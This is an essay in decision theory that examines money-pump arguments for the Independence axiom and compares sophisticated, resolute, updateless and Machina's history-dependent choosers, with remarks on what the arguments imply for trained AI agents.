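*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem by reversing the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the dean first offers to let the academic keep job 1 for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers job 3 in exchange for job 1, and if the academic refuses again, the dean offers job 2 instead. Accepting any offer ends the scheme, and an academic who refuses all three keeps job 1 for free.

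The table starts from the last offer, as the academic's reasoning does.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: job 2 for job 1 | Job 2 | Job 1 | Accept |
| Second: job 3 for job 1 | Job 3 | Job 2, by accepting the third offer | Accept |
| First: pay $20 to keep job 1 | Job 1, less $20 | Job 3, by accepting the second offer | Accept |

The academic pays $20 at the first node and keeps the job they already had.

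This tree is *BI-terminating*, which means that every choice backward induction recommends leaves the agent with no further choices. The academic therefore doesn't need to predict how they would behave after a mistake. It is enough that they choose rationally, and trust themselves to do so, at nodes they can reach without making a mistake.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by contradiction. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. The academic then reaches the second offer with their rationality and self-trust intact. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. They would then expect to accept job 2 at the third offer, but they prefer job 3, which they could have had by accepting the second. So refusing the second offer is irrational, and they would accept job 3. But they prefer job 1 less $20 to job 3, so they should have accepted the first offer, which contradicts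 the supposition that refusing it was rational.

The payment can also be much larger. Suppose the academic will always pay one cent more for a job they prefer, however much the jobs already cost. With a long enough series of offers, the dean can charge more than $1 million at the first node.

None of this assumes that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on the principle that if preferences force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. The book doesn't try to show that avoiding circular preferences is useful.

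### Pumps against violations of Independence

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives a similar pump for agents that violate Independence. One such agent prefers A to B, but prefers a gamble that yields B with probability *p* and C otherwise to a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Because it strictly prefers the gamble with B, it would still prefer that gamble after paying some small fee.

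The agent starts with the mixture with B. It can pay the fee now and get no further offers. If it doesn't pay, a chance event decides whether it gets C or reaches a choice node, where it can keep B or swap it for A.

1. At the choice node, the agent would swap B for A, because it prefers A.
2. So if it doesn't pay, it really faces a chance *p* of A, and otherwise C.
3. It prefers the mixture with B, even after the fee, so it pays.

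If it had declined to pay and then kept B, it would have had the same mixture for free. The same chance event decides the result either way, so paying leaves it worse off by the fee whatever happens.

The lock-in example is a case of this pump. A is $1 million for sure, B is a 50% chance of $3 million, C is nothing, *p* is 2/3, and the fee is $10,000. The example matches Gustafsson's setup exactly if we suppose that the agent already holds a ticket for B and that A is a swap on offer at the choice node. These assumptions don't change the sophisticated chooser's reasoning. The tree is BI-terminating because the agent has no choices left after it pays or after it takes A.

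The original Allais paradox needs a different tree because its preferences don't include the direct reversal that the first pump exploits. Most people prefer $1 million for certain (gamble 1) to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (gamble 2). They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (gamble 4) to an 11% chance of $1 million (gamble 3).

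Suppose a coin toss will give an agent with these preferences either gamble 2 or gamble 3. After the toss, a trader will offer, for a $2 fee, to swap gamble 2 for gamble 1 or gamble 3 for gamble 4. The agent would accept either swap. But before the toss, the agent has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps, so they only add the fee. A sophisticated chooser therefore pays $1 before the toss to prevent the offers, although it could refuse them for free after the toss.

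These pumps don't establish the full Independence axiom by themselves, because an agent might prefer A to B but be *indifferent* between the two mixtures. Gustafsson describes a strange theory like this, in which some outcomes cancel out an equal chance of a good one. An agent that follows it prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but loses that preference when each comes with a 50% chance of a canceling outcome. Gustafsson can still construct a pump against such preferences by making A slightly worse, so that the indifference becomes a reversal. This requires assuming that the agent's preferences are transitive and that making one possible outcome worse makes the whole gamble worse. He also has to assume completeness to rule out preferential gaps between the mixtures.

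### Agents that dislike unknown odds

Elga and Gustafsson extend the pumps to agents that care whether they know the odds. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. A ticket on a color from one of the urns pays $100 if the ball drawn from that urn is that color.

An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown urn, and likewise for black. No probabilities for the unknown urn would explain both preferences. If the agent thought red was less likely than black in the unknown urn, it should have preferred to bet on black from that urn.

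Now suppose the agent can learn whether the two balls match before it sees either. If they match, the two tickets on red win or lose together, so the agent is indifferent between them. If they differ, the result depends on which of the two tickets the agent would then prefer.

Suppose the agent learns that the balls differ. If it then finds red from the unknown urn at least as good as red from the known urn, its original preference for red from the known urn disappears whichever answer it gets. Otherwise, it still prefers red from the known urn. But when the balls differ, a ticket on red from either urn wins exactly when the ticket on black from the other urn does. The agent must therefore now prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn, which reverses its original preference. Since it would be indifferent between the tickets on black if the balls matched, that preference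 also disappears whichever answer it gets.

Either way, the agent now has a preference that it knows it will later lose. Suppose it prefers red from the known urn and holds that ticket, which carries a $1 fee. It can pay another $1 to keep the ticket and end the scheme. Otherwise it will learn whether the balls match, and can then swap its ticket for red from the unknown urn with no fee. It foresees that it would swap after either answer. Because it now prefers its own ticket, even with $2 in fees, it pays the extra dollar. It could have kept the ticket for $1 by refusing every offer.

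This tree is also BI-terminating, so the argument doesn't need the strong form of backward induction that Seidenfeld used. It doesn't assume that the agent has probabilities either. A similar argument works against agents that like unknown odds, and Elga and Gustafsson use a different tree to exploit naive choosers. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. They also assume that once the agent learns something, it ignores what its tickets would have paid in the cases it has ruled out. They call this Learning Elimination. It amounts to separability, so the argument doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences still depend on risks that are already over.

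### Two meanings of "exploited"

Writers disagree about whether foresight protects an agent from exploitation. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, for example, claimed in 2009 that ambiguity-averse agents avoid dominated choices if they choose in a sophisticated way. Part of the disagreement is about which decision trees to consider, and part arises because "exploited" has two meanings.

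A trader can exploit an agent by getting it to abandon its own plan. The naive chooser that pays to switch Yudkowsky's device to B, and then pays to switch it back, loses money this way. A sophisticated chooser never does, because it starts only plans that it will finish, and so it ends up with what it expected.

A trader can also exploit an agent by selling it something it could have kept for free, and sophisticated choosers are vulnerable to this. The academic in the Upfront Money Pump makes one choice, never regrets it or departs from the plan, and is still $20 poorer than if they had refused every offer.

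The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* shows how easily people confuse these ideas. It points out that the standard pump works only on an agent that treats each choice as its last, and that an agent could look at the whole decision tree instead. This is a good reply to the standard pump, but the academic in the Upfront Money Pump does look at the whole tree, and pays because of what they foresee. A sophisticated chooser can also satisfy separability while remembering every offer it refused, as long as those offers don't affect which of its remaining options it prefers.

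*Money-Pump Arguments* doesn't count passing up a sure gain as exploitation. Suppose a trader offers an agent a little more money at each step, forever, but takes it all back and charges a fee if the agent never stops. Whenever the agent stops, it could have had more by accepting one more offer first. Even an expected utility maximizer has to pass up a sure gain here, so passing one up can't show that an agent's preferences are irrational.

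Siniscalchi's version of the Allais paradox falls between these cases. His agent could get $1 million for certain by waiting and then taking the safe option, but it foresees that it would gamble instead. So it settles at the start for a choice that pays $900,000 with 11% probability and $1 million otherwise. This never pays more than the safe plan and sometimes pays less, although nobody has sold the agent anything it already had.

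A defender of sophisticated choice can reply that the better plan was never available to the agent. The academic can't make their future self refuse job 3 and job 2, so at the first node they can't choose to keep job 1 for free. Paying $20 is the best option they can bring about. This matters for Thornley's version of the AI argument, because its first premise is about strategies dominated by another *available* strategy. If a strategy is available only when the agent would carry it out, no available strategy dominates the sophisticated chooser's, and the pumps don't support the premise.

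Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational given the academic's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves. Nothing external prevents the academic from refusing all three offers. The only obstacle is that they would want to accept, because their preferences are circular.

In the lock-in example, too, the agent's preferences never change, so it can't blame the payment on a change of taste.

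This answer is convincing against the claim that the agent is merely unlucky in its options. It doesn't show that the preferences alone are at fault, because the agent pays only if it also follows separability, choosing at each node by what it can still reach. A resolute chooser with the same preferences would keep both B and its money. The pumps show that the preferences and separability together lose the agent money, so Gustafsson needs a separate argument for keeping separability.

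Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable proves an agent irrational. He compares the agent to a couple with shared assets. The wife would pay to swap *x* for *y*, or *z* for *x*, and her husband would pay to swap *y* for *z*. A trader can offer each swap in turn to the spouse who wants it, and so charge the couple for getting back what they started with. Neither spouse has circular preferences or has chosen irrationally. They lose money because neither controls what the other does, and Rabinowicz thinks an agent may similarly lack control over its later choices without being irrational at any one time. He acknowledges that the comparison is weaker for circular preferences, because the academic expects to have the same preferences later.

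He suggests a compromise he calls wise choice. A wise chooser considers only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them, as Strotz recommended, but it takes into account that adopting a plan may affect what it does later. If it knows it tends to keep to its plans, it can count "don't pay, then take B" among its options, and it has no reason to pay for the lock. If it knows it would switch to A anyway, it should pay.

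## McClennen's resolute chooser and the objections to it

The money pumps in the last section work against sophisticated choosers because these agents satisfy separability, which means that at each node they consider only what they can still reach. Edward McClennen thought a rational agent need not satisfy separability. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) showed that Independence follows from several plausible-looking conditions on choice over time, then argued that a rational agent need not accept them all. His alternative is the resolute chooser, which ranks whole plans at the start, adopts the best one, and lets that plan shape its later choices.

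### Which condition each chooser gives up

McClennen's conditions include dynamic consistency and separability. Another, which I'll call the single-move condition, requires an agent to pick the same plan whether it makes its choices one at a time or settles them all in one move at the start. As Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains, each kind of chooser violates a different condition. A naive chooser abandons its plan, which violates dynamic consistency. A sophisticated chooser violates the single-move condition, because it would pick a better plan if it could settle everything at once. A resolute chooser satisfies both, but it violates separability. (McClennen counts the sophisticated chooser as dynamically consistent because it carries out every plan it adopts, even though that often isn't the plan it liked best.)

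McClennen compares the three in a decision tree based on an example by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but it prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. At the start, it can take a simple gamble that has a 34% chance of paying $2,401 and otherwise pays $1. Or it can enter a lottery that has a 34% chance of letting it choose between the certain $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise pays nothing. Entering the lottery and then choosing the 33/34 chance gives it a 33% chance of $2,500 overall, which is the prospect it likes best.

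The naive chooser enters the lottery and takes the certain $2,400 if it reaches the choice. If the same draw decides both gambles, it always ends up with a dollar less than the simple gamble would have paid. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the simple gamble. The resolute chooser enters the lottery and takes the risk, though it would take the $2,400 if someone offered it that choice on its own. In McClennen's words, it treats its evaluation at the start as "dispositive of evaluation in the future".

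### The argument from results

McClennen defends resoluteness on the pragmatic ground that resolute agents do better by their own standards. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, uses the story of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer toward the Sirens. A sophisticated chooser does something similar when it pays someone to carry out instructions that it can't later revoke. Such precautions use up resources, reduce the agent's flexibility, and often only partly work. McClennen calls the result second best. He thinks a theory of rational choice that forces agents to settle for it fails by the standard of consequences that the theory's defenders accept.

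McClennen's argument is about an agent that remains in control but reconsiders its plan at every step, even when it has learned nothing relevant. It does not apply if the Sirens' song overpowers Ulysses, as an addictive drug might. In that case, he needs to be tied to the mast.

The argument is strongest in the lock-in example, where the resolute chooser ends up $10,000 richer than the sophisticated chooser in every outcome. The resolute chooser therefore does better by both the agent's initial preferences and its later ones.

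The Kahneman and Tversky tree gives weaker support for resolute choice. The resolute chooser gets the prospect it prefers at the start, but 66% of the time it gets nothing while the sophisticated chooser gets a dollar. The resolute chooser does better only if the agent's preferences at the start are the right standard. A defender of separability can reply that an agent at a later node should use the preferences it has then.

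In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek adopts a more general objection from the philosopher David Velleman. An agent can sensibly pick a plan because it expects the plan to succeed. But if it picks its whole procedure for choosing because that procedure succeeds, it must already be using some procedure to choose, and which procedure is correct was the question in dispute. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a procedure rational.

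This objection doesn't carry over to training. Reward-based training changes an agent according to the results of its behavior, so it can favor a procedure that nobody has justified.

### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

McClennen also compares resolute choice to cooperation. He argues that an agent that satisfies separability can't really coordinate with its future self. It can only predict what that self will do and adjust to it, as it would with a stranger. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he later described his 1990 book as a defense of agents that can coordinate with their future selves, and extended the idea to cooperation between different people.

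Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, illustrates this with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. Irene likes this less than simply keeping to her diet, both when she makes the plan and when she has to carry it out. The lock-in example has the same structure:

| | Keeps to plan | Binds itself in advance | Abandons plan |
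|---|---|---|---|
| Irene, when planning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene, when dieting | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Lock-in agent, at the start | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.400 |
| Lock-in agent, at the choice | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1 |

In both cases, the earlier and later selves would rather keep to the plan than bind themselves. Piper compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each look after their own interests both do worse than if they had cooperated. McClennen hopes the later self will cooperate because it too would have been worse off if they had bound themselves.

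But the later self moves second, so once Irene has left the dentist's office with her jaw free, she can still abandon her diet, which she now values at 5 rather than 3. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief might keep her to it. But if she cares only about what she can still get, having avoided a wired jaw gives her no reason to diet. The argument shows that both selves gain if Irene is resolute, but she has to give up separability before that gain can motivate her.

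Appealing to both selves also limits the case for resoluteness, because sometimes only the earlier self benefits. If the lock-in agent has no way to bind itself, a sophisticated chooser would end up with A, which the later self values at 1, while the resolute plan gives that self only 0.75. Similarly, at the choice in the Kahneman and Tversky tree, the later self would rather have the $2,401 that the simple gamble would have paid than the risky option the plan requires.

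### How a plan could control later choices

McClennen never settled how adopting a plan makes an agent follow it. According to Rabinowicz, he said in 1990 that the plan changes the agent's preferences. By 1997, he thought the plan might also make deviating impossible, or work through a separate preference for being steadfast. He admitted that he had no fully satisfactory account. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts and rejects them all. His objections are about what is rational, so we also have to ask whether each one is relevant to a trained agent.

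On the *counter-preferential* account, the agent follows its plan even though it prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this plainly irrational. The agent's preferences are supposed to reflect everything it cares about, so it has no remaining reason to follow the plan. At the later node, the agent can get something it prefers both to following the plan and to what it would have had without the plan, so it doesn't help to reply that following the plan is the better of those two.

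This objection concerns justification, and training can instill a disposition to carry out plans without justifying it. A trained agent could act against its preferences for as long as doing so earned reward. The objection would matter if the agent examined its own choices and dropped habits it couldn't defend, as Omohundro expected self-improving machines to do. We also can't tell from a trained agent's choices alone whether it is overriding a preference. If it takes A when offered only A and B, but takes B in the lock-in tree, it may be overriding a preference for A, or it may prefer B in that tree, as Machina's history-dependent chooser does.

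On the *revision* account, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it later prefers to follow the plan. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, this counts against its original preferences. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He also treats revising one's preferences as an extra option that the original decision tree didn't include. If that option costs enough, the agent will reject it and still be exploited.

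The point about changed preferences does apply to AI. Training might work by making a cautious agent, like the one in the lock-in example, revise its preferences. That would defeat the argument that the agent could keep those preferences through training because resoluteness protects it from exploitation.

That doesn't mean training has produced an expected utility maximizer. If the agent now prefers B to A everywhere, including when the choice stands alone, it no longer violates Independence in this particular way. But the agent might prefer B only after adopting a plan to take it, and return to its old preferences at the start of the next tree. It would then still violate Independence from one tree to the next without losing money. The point about cost seems weaker for a trained agent, which may revise its preferences automatically whenever it adopts a plan, rather than by choosing to.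 A trader would then have no separate option to make expensive.

The *constraint* account says that an agent can't deviate from a plan once it has adopted it. Gustafsson finds this implausible because people can usually break their plans. It could be literally true of software, since a developer could build one component that writes the plan and another that carries it out but can't change it. Gustafsson also objects that such a constraint changes the tree, and this objection seems right even for software. In the lock-in example, the constrained agent has a free lock. A sophisticated chooser with a free lock would use it and also get 0.429, so the result would not be evidence that resolute choice is better than sophisticated choice.

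On the *second-order* account, the agent keeps its ordinary preferences but also has an overriding preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson points out that the axioms apply to an agent's overall preferences, which should already include the preference for steadfastness. This turns the account into the *fine-grained* one, where the agent cares about keeping to its plan and the description of each outcome includes whether the agent kept to it.

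Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about sticking to a plan for its own sake. An academic who refuses job 2 at the last offer because they once planned to refuse it is giving weight to a decision whose reasons no longer apply. Wanting not to be a money pump is no better as a reason, because by the last offer any chance the academic has missed is a sunk cost. Even at the first offer, a rational academic can foresee that they won't keep job 1 for free, and should treat that outcome as already lost. Gustafsson acknowledges that this argument goes beyond formal consistency and restricts what an agent may rationally want.

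Training imposes no such restriction. If keeping to plans often earned reward, an agent might come to value doing so for its own sake, whether or not that is rational. Describing outcomes this finely also makes the AI argument less informative. An agent that cares about its plans might maximize expected utility over outcomes whose descriptions include whether it kept them, but we could infer little from this about what it would do with money or power.

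On the weaker, *conservative* account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help the academic, who does prefer to deviate, but it matters for agents with preferential gaps. Gustafsson doubts that an agent with no preference either way would be irrational to deviate. Again, a trained agent could have the habit of sticking to its plan even if rationality doesn't require it.

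### Resoluteness as self-control

Rabinowicz accepts more of McClennen's case than Gustafsson does. He agrees that resolute agents escape exploitation, and he doesn't think resoluteness changes the decision tree. A resolute agent "is not a robot", he writes. It could deviate from its plan at every node, so sticking to the plan isn't an extra move at the start of the tree.

A resolute agent needs a plan worth adopting, and circular preferences may not provide one. The academic can rule out paying $20 to keep job 1, since keeping it for free is better. But each of the three jobs is worse than one of the others. If the academic still finds some of them acceptable, they can resolve to get one of those and avoid the money pump. Otherwise, no plan is justified. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that an agent always finds at least one option acceptable.

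Rabinowicz disagrees with McClennen about what rationality requires. He regards resoluteness as self-control over time, an ability that varies between people and usually works better over short periods than long ones. Resoluteness is good to have, but his comparison with the couple suggests that an agent can lack it without being irrational. In *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008), he concludes that exploitation arguments support only conditional advice: an agent that wants to be able to lack unity over time without being exploited had better satisfy the constraints.

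This view is the easiest to apply to trained agents because it treats how resolute an agent is as a factual question and a matter of degree. Rabinowicz suggests that people can strengthen their self-control with practice and may partly inherit it. An AI agent might likewise keep to a plan for ten steps but not for a thousand. The less it can rely on itself to follow its plan later, the more it would gain from having preferences that satisfy Independence, since its later choices would then fit the plan without any resolve.

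### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory, which its supporters developed on the forum LessWrong from 2009, leads to similar behavior by a different route. When an agent that updates sees a coin land heads, it ignores what would have happened on tails and chooses the best action given heads. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best under its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. It then takes the action the policy assigns to heads, but its choice still depends on what the policy achieves on tails.

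With the valuation from the lock-in example, an updateless agent, like the resolute chooser, takes B and pays nothing because that policy looks best from the start.

If it maximized expected utility instead, it would act just like an updating agent in this tree. The two can differ when what happens on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another, for example because someone has predicted its policy.

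Scott Garrabrant, a decision theory researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion in a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post. He calls expected utility maximization a mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes or implies that once an agent has observed something, it no longer cares about the worlds in which it would have observed something else. He thinks the discovery of updatelessness should have shown people that all of utility theory was wrong.

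This describes the arguments in the last two sections well. Hammond's consistency premise, Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability and Elga and Gustafsson's Learning Elimination assumption all require the agent to ignore branches that didn't happen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve observations, but it assumes Independence, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that axiom.

Updateless agents don't necessarily violate Independence, even if Garrabrant is right about the arguments. One commenter on the post pointed out that an updateless agent can satisfy the axiom when it chooses between policies. It would then rank whole policies by an ordinary utility function. An updateless agent gives up separability, but that leaves open whether its preferences between policies satisfy Independence.

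Benja Fallenstein had argued in 2012 that these preferences should satisfy Independence too. In her thought experiment, a genie picks a complete plan for every possible situation on someone's behalf. If one result of an experiment would make a plan look better to the genie and the other would make it look no worse, she argued, the genie should already like the plan more than it does. The 2026 post replies that real agents, unlike the genie, live through their decisions in time. Garrabrant could reply more directly that Fallenstein judges the plan separately under each result, a step that an agent that cares about the whole policy may reject.

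A resolute chooser follows a plan because it adopted it, while an updateless agent doesn't need to have adopted a plan. Suppose both have the lock-in valuation but start thinking about the problem only after the chance event, when they already face the choice. The resolute chooser has no plan to honor, so it takes A. The updateless agent works out which policy would have looked best beforehand and takes B. McClennen left room for a version of resolute choice that does this too. A passage quoted in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of Piper's book, allows an agent to consider "what one would have resolved to do" if it had thought about the matter earlier.

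McClennen's resolute chooser and an updateless agent also differ in what they prefer when they make the choice. The resolute chooser would prefer A if it considered the choice afresh, so it needs something to hold it to the plan. An updateless agent judges everything from its prior, so it has no new preference to resist, and Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preferences doesn't apply. His other objection still applies, since he would ask why the agent should care about a branch that it knows didn't happen.

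This difference could affect how a trained agent behaves. A language model often begins work in the middle of a task that someone else started, before it has made any plan. A disposition to honor its own plans would have no effect in that case, but an updateless disposition would still apply. To act on the updateless disposition, the model would have to decide how far back its prior goes, and therefore which branches it can no longer reach should still count.

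### The 2026 debate about resolute choice

*On The Independence Axiom* defends violations of Independence by appeal to resolute choice. It argues that an agent can drop separability and Independence and still be safe from money pumps, as long as it keeps dynamic consistency. The post originally said that sophisticated choosers were also safe.

Elliott Thornley raised four objections to the post, including that sophisticated choosers can still be money pumped in the usual sense. The post's author agreed with this point and added a correction. Thornley also argued that some of the theories the post cites against Independence were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should. He added the familiar reply that disappointment can explain the usual Allais choices without any violation of Independence.

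Thornley's remaining objection was that the post hadn't addressed Gustafsson's case against resolute choice, which Thornley summarized as a dilemma. When a resolute agent follows its plan, it either acts against its own preferences, which seems irrational, or changes its preferences, which doesn't defend the ones it had.

The post's author answered that a third kind of agent neither overrides its preferences nor changes them. The example was an agent that tries to maximize the long-run growth rate of its wealth. The author argued that this agent's preferences are about its whole trajectory, so it prefers the same strategy at every node. It seems to act against its preferences only if we assume that its real preferences at a node must ignore everything outside the part of the tree that starts there.

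This reply answers the dilemma, but it defends a different agent from the one McClennen described, because an agent whose preferences already favor the plan at every node does not need resolve. Such an agent is closer to Machina's history-dependent chooser or to an updateless agent, and anyone who defends it still has to explain why branches it can no longer reach should matter to it.

The agent in the growth-rate example may not be a resolute chooser. One commenter noted that anyone who satisfies Independence also sticks to their plans, so the author needed a case where the agent would favor deviating if it looked at a node afresh, but follows its plan anyway. Another argued that an ordinary expected utility maximizer could make the same choices as the growth-rate agent. The author disputed this, and they didn't reach agreement.

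The commenter who asked for such a case also turned McClennen's pragmatic argument against resolute choice. An agent that violates separability sometimes picks an option it likes less than another available one. The commenter argued that the agent then forgoes a gain it could have had, which is exactly what made money pumps seem bad. A resolute chooser can answer that its policy does better when success is measured from the start rather than at the time of each later choice.

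Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether agents that satisfy Independence would tend to gain control of more resources if many AI agents with different ways of making decisions competed in a free market. His question is about what would happen rather than what is rational. One commenter replied that the answer depends on the measure, and that agents that maximize expected resources will do well if we compare agents by their expected resources. Reward-based training has such a measure because it scores an agent's whole policy by its expected return.

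## Machina's chooser, whose preferences depend on risks already run

A resolute chooser has to resist its later preferences. In the paper that introduced history-dependent choice, Machina argued that an agent can violate Independence without facing this conflict. Its earlier and later preferences conflict only if, on reaching a node, it evaluates the rest of the tree as though the other branches had never existed. An expected utility maximizer can safely do that because the value it places on one branch never depends on the others. Agents that violate Independence don't value branches separately before a chance event, and Machina saw no reason for them to start once the event is over.

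Machina's main case, as Lotito presents it, is a two-stage version of the Allais paradox. An agent has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The other 89% of the time, the agent gets $1 million in one decision tree and nothing in a second. Someone with the usual Allais preferences wants to take the sure million in the first tree and gamble in the second. If they consider only the outcomes they can still reach, they face the same choice in both trees, so they have to abandon their preferred plan in one of them. If they also consider the branch they missed, they can carry out both plans.

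Machina held that for such an agent, a risk that did not materialize is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant. Similarly, someone who had pizza for lunch may not want it for dinner, and few people would say they should choose dinner as if they had skipped lunch.

### The rule

Suppose that the agent assigns a value V to every whole gamble, and that it has reached a node it had a probability *p* of reaching. Let Z stand for what the other branches held. Machina's agent picks the option X that maximizes

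V(X with probability *p*, otherwise Z).

The function V is the same at every node. After several chance events, *p* is the product of their probabilities, and Z combines everything the agent has missed. At each node the agent therefore compares whole gambles that it could already compare at the start, so it still prefers the plan it preferred then.

In the lock-in example, *p* is 2/3 and Z is nothing. At the choice node, the agent therefore still compares A at 0.400 with B at 0.429, and it takes B because it counts the 1/3 risk it has already run.

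If it had more than a 3/4 chance of reaching the node, it would take A, just as it would have planned to.

The agent's choice also depends on what it would have received on the other branch. Suppose it would have received $1 million if it had not reached the choice. Taking A then means a guaranteed $1 million, worth 1. Taking B means equal chances of $3 million, $1 million and nothing. That gamble is worth 0.8 under the extended valuation from the discussion of betweenness, which gives shortfalls three times the weight of excesses. So the agent takes A, although its options and the probability of reaching them are the same as before.

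### "You had your chance"

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather flip a fair coin than hand it to either. This violates Independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good results is exactly as good as each of them. Before the flip, Benjamin has her confirm in writing that she prefers flipping a coin to giving the treat to Abigail. When Abigail wins the flip, Benjamin produces the statement and asks for another. His mother tells him "You had your chance" and gives Abigail the treat.

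Under Machina's rule, the mother counts the half chance Benjamin has already had as well as her remaining options. If only the remaining options counted, Benjamin would be right, because they are the same three as before. But giving the treat to Abigail now completes a procedure that gave each child a half chance. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that a second flip would turn it into a procedure that gave Benjamin a 3/4 chance and Abigail 1/4. They think a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, even if the person doesn't end up getting it. On that view, by flipping again the mother would take back a benefit she had already given Abigail.

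The mother's coin flip is a convincing case of a past chance event that should affect a present choice. It supports less than Machina needs, because the mother still has a reason to treat her children fairly after the flip, while the lock-in agent has nobody to be fair to. Gul and Lantto set the example aside for a similar reason. They think it has more to do with fairness in sharing something indivisible than with rational choice under uncertainty in general.

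Bradley and Stefánsson also reach a different verdict when nobody else is involved. They consider someone betting on the color of a ball who, before betting, learns something that makes the odds less clear. They see no lasting benefit that the bettor would preserve by sticking to the bet he or she first preferred, so they don't use the case to argue against separability.

### No plan to keep and no preference to override

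Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's resolute chooser as the same kind of agent, and notes that Machina listed resolute choice among the precursors of his approach. The two agents do behave alike if they know the whole decision tree from the start, plan correctly and meet no surprises.

But at the choice node, the resolute chooser prefers A and takes B because that was its plan, while Machina's agent prefers B. Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preferences therefore doesn't apply to Machina's agent. His reply that a change of preferences concedes the argument doesn't apply either, because V never changes.

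Machina's agent takes B without needing a plan. Like an updateless agent, and unlike a resolute chooser, it does so even if it first thinks about the problem at the choice node, as long as it knows about the 1/3 risk it has survived.

An unexpected offer would also distinguish Machina's agent from a resolute chooser. Suppose someone at the choice node offers a sure sum in place of B, and a resolute chooser considers the offer afresh because its plan didn't cover it. It values B at $750,000 and accepts anything above that. Machina's agent compares whole gambles. To it, a 2/3 chance of a sure sum *s* is worth 0.4*s* and B is worth 0.429, so it turns down any offer below about $1.07 million.

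Machina's agent needs more information than a resolute chooser, which only has to remember its plan. Machina's agent has to know how likely it was to reach its current node and what the other branches held, including what it would have chosen there.

### Putting the history into the outcomes

A defender of Independence can, like the philosopher John Broome, accept everything the mother does and deny that she violates the axiom. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair flip" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, and the mother prefers the first. If the outcomes are described this way, she can maximize expected utility by flipping the coin once and accepting the result. Bradley and Stefánsson note that she then satisfies separability formally, though perhaps not in spirit.

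An outcome can even include things that never happened. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) describes someone who has decided to walk out of an argument with a friend, Barbara, and wants to slam the door only if Barbara would have shouted at them had they stayed. If outcomes cover only what people actually do, this preference depends on something other than outcomes. It depends only on outcomes if "left calmly, and she would have shouted" counts as a different outcome from "left calmly, and she wouldn't have". Perea follows Hammond's broad view of consequences here.

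At the extreme, one could answer every counterexample to Independence by including the whole gamble in the description of each of its outcomes, so that a million dollars from a sure thing and from a 2/3 chance would be different outcomes. Buchak calls this global individuation. But Independence restricts an agent only by connecting its choices between gambles that share outcomes. If no outcome appears in two gambles that the agent could really face, the agent satisfies the axiom whatever it chooses.

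Broome's limit is that two outcomes count as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. The outcomes of the fair flip easily meet this condition. To treat the lock-in agent's outcomes as different, one would have to show that it can be rational to care whether a million dollars came after a risk or without one. Machina and his critics disagreed about this, so the limit can't settle their dispute. The agent in the example is also stipulated to care only about money, so adding anything else to its outcomes would misdescribe the agent.

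### Where the past begins

Machina's rule uses the probability of reaching a node, which depends on where the tree starts. The lock-in agent's tree starts just before the 1/3 risk. The agent has presumably survived other risks in its life, and the argument for counting this risk seems to apply to those too.

Suppose that, counting all these risks, the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the choice and would otherwise have had nothing. A is then worth about $334 and B about $500, a ratio of almost exactly 2 to 3, which is also the ratio of their average payouts. When *p* is tiny, the denominator in the agent's formula is close to 3 for every option, so the agent ranks options by their average payout alone. If it counted its whole past, it would lose the caution that made it violate Independence.

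A similar result holds for other prizes on the missed branches. If an agent's preferences respond smoothly to small changes in probability, the agent will rank options at a very improbable node roughly as some expected utility maximizer would.

One reply is that the tree begins when the agent takes up the problem. The choice then depends on something that seems arbitrary, because the agent chooses B if it takes up the problem just before the chance event and A if just afterward.

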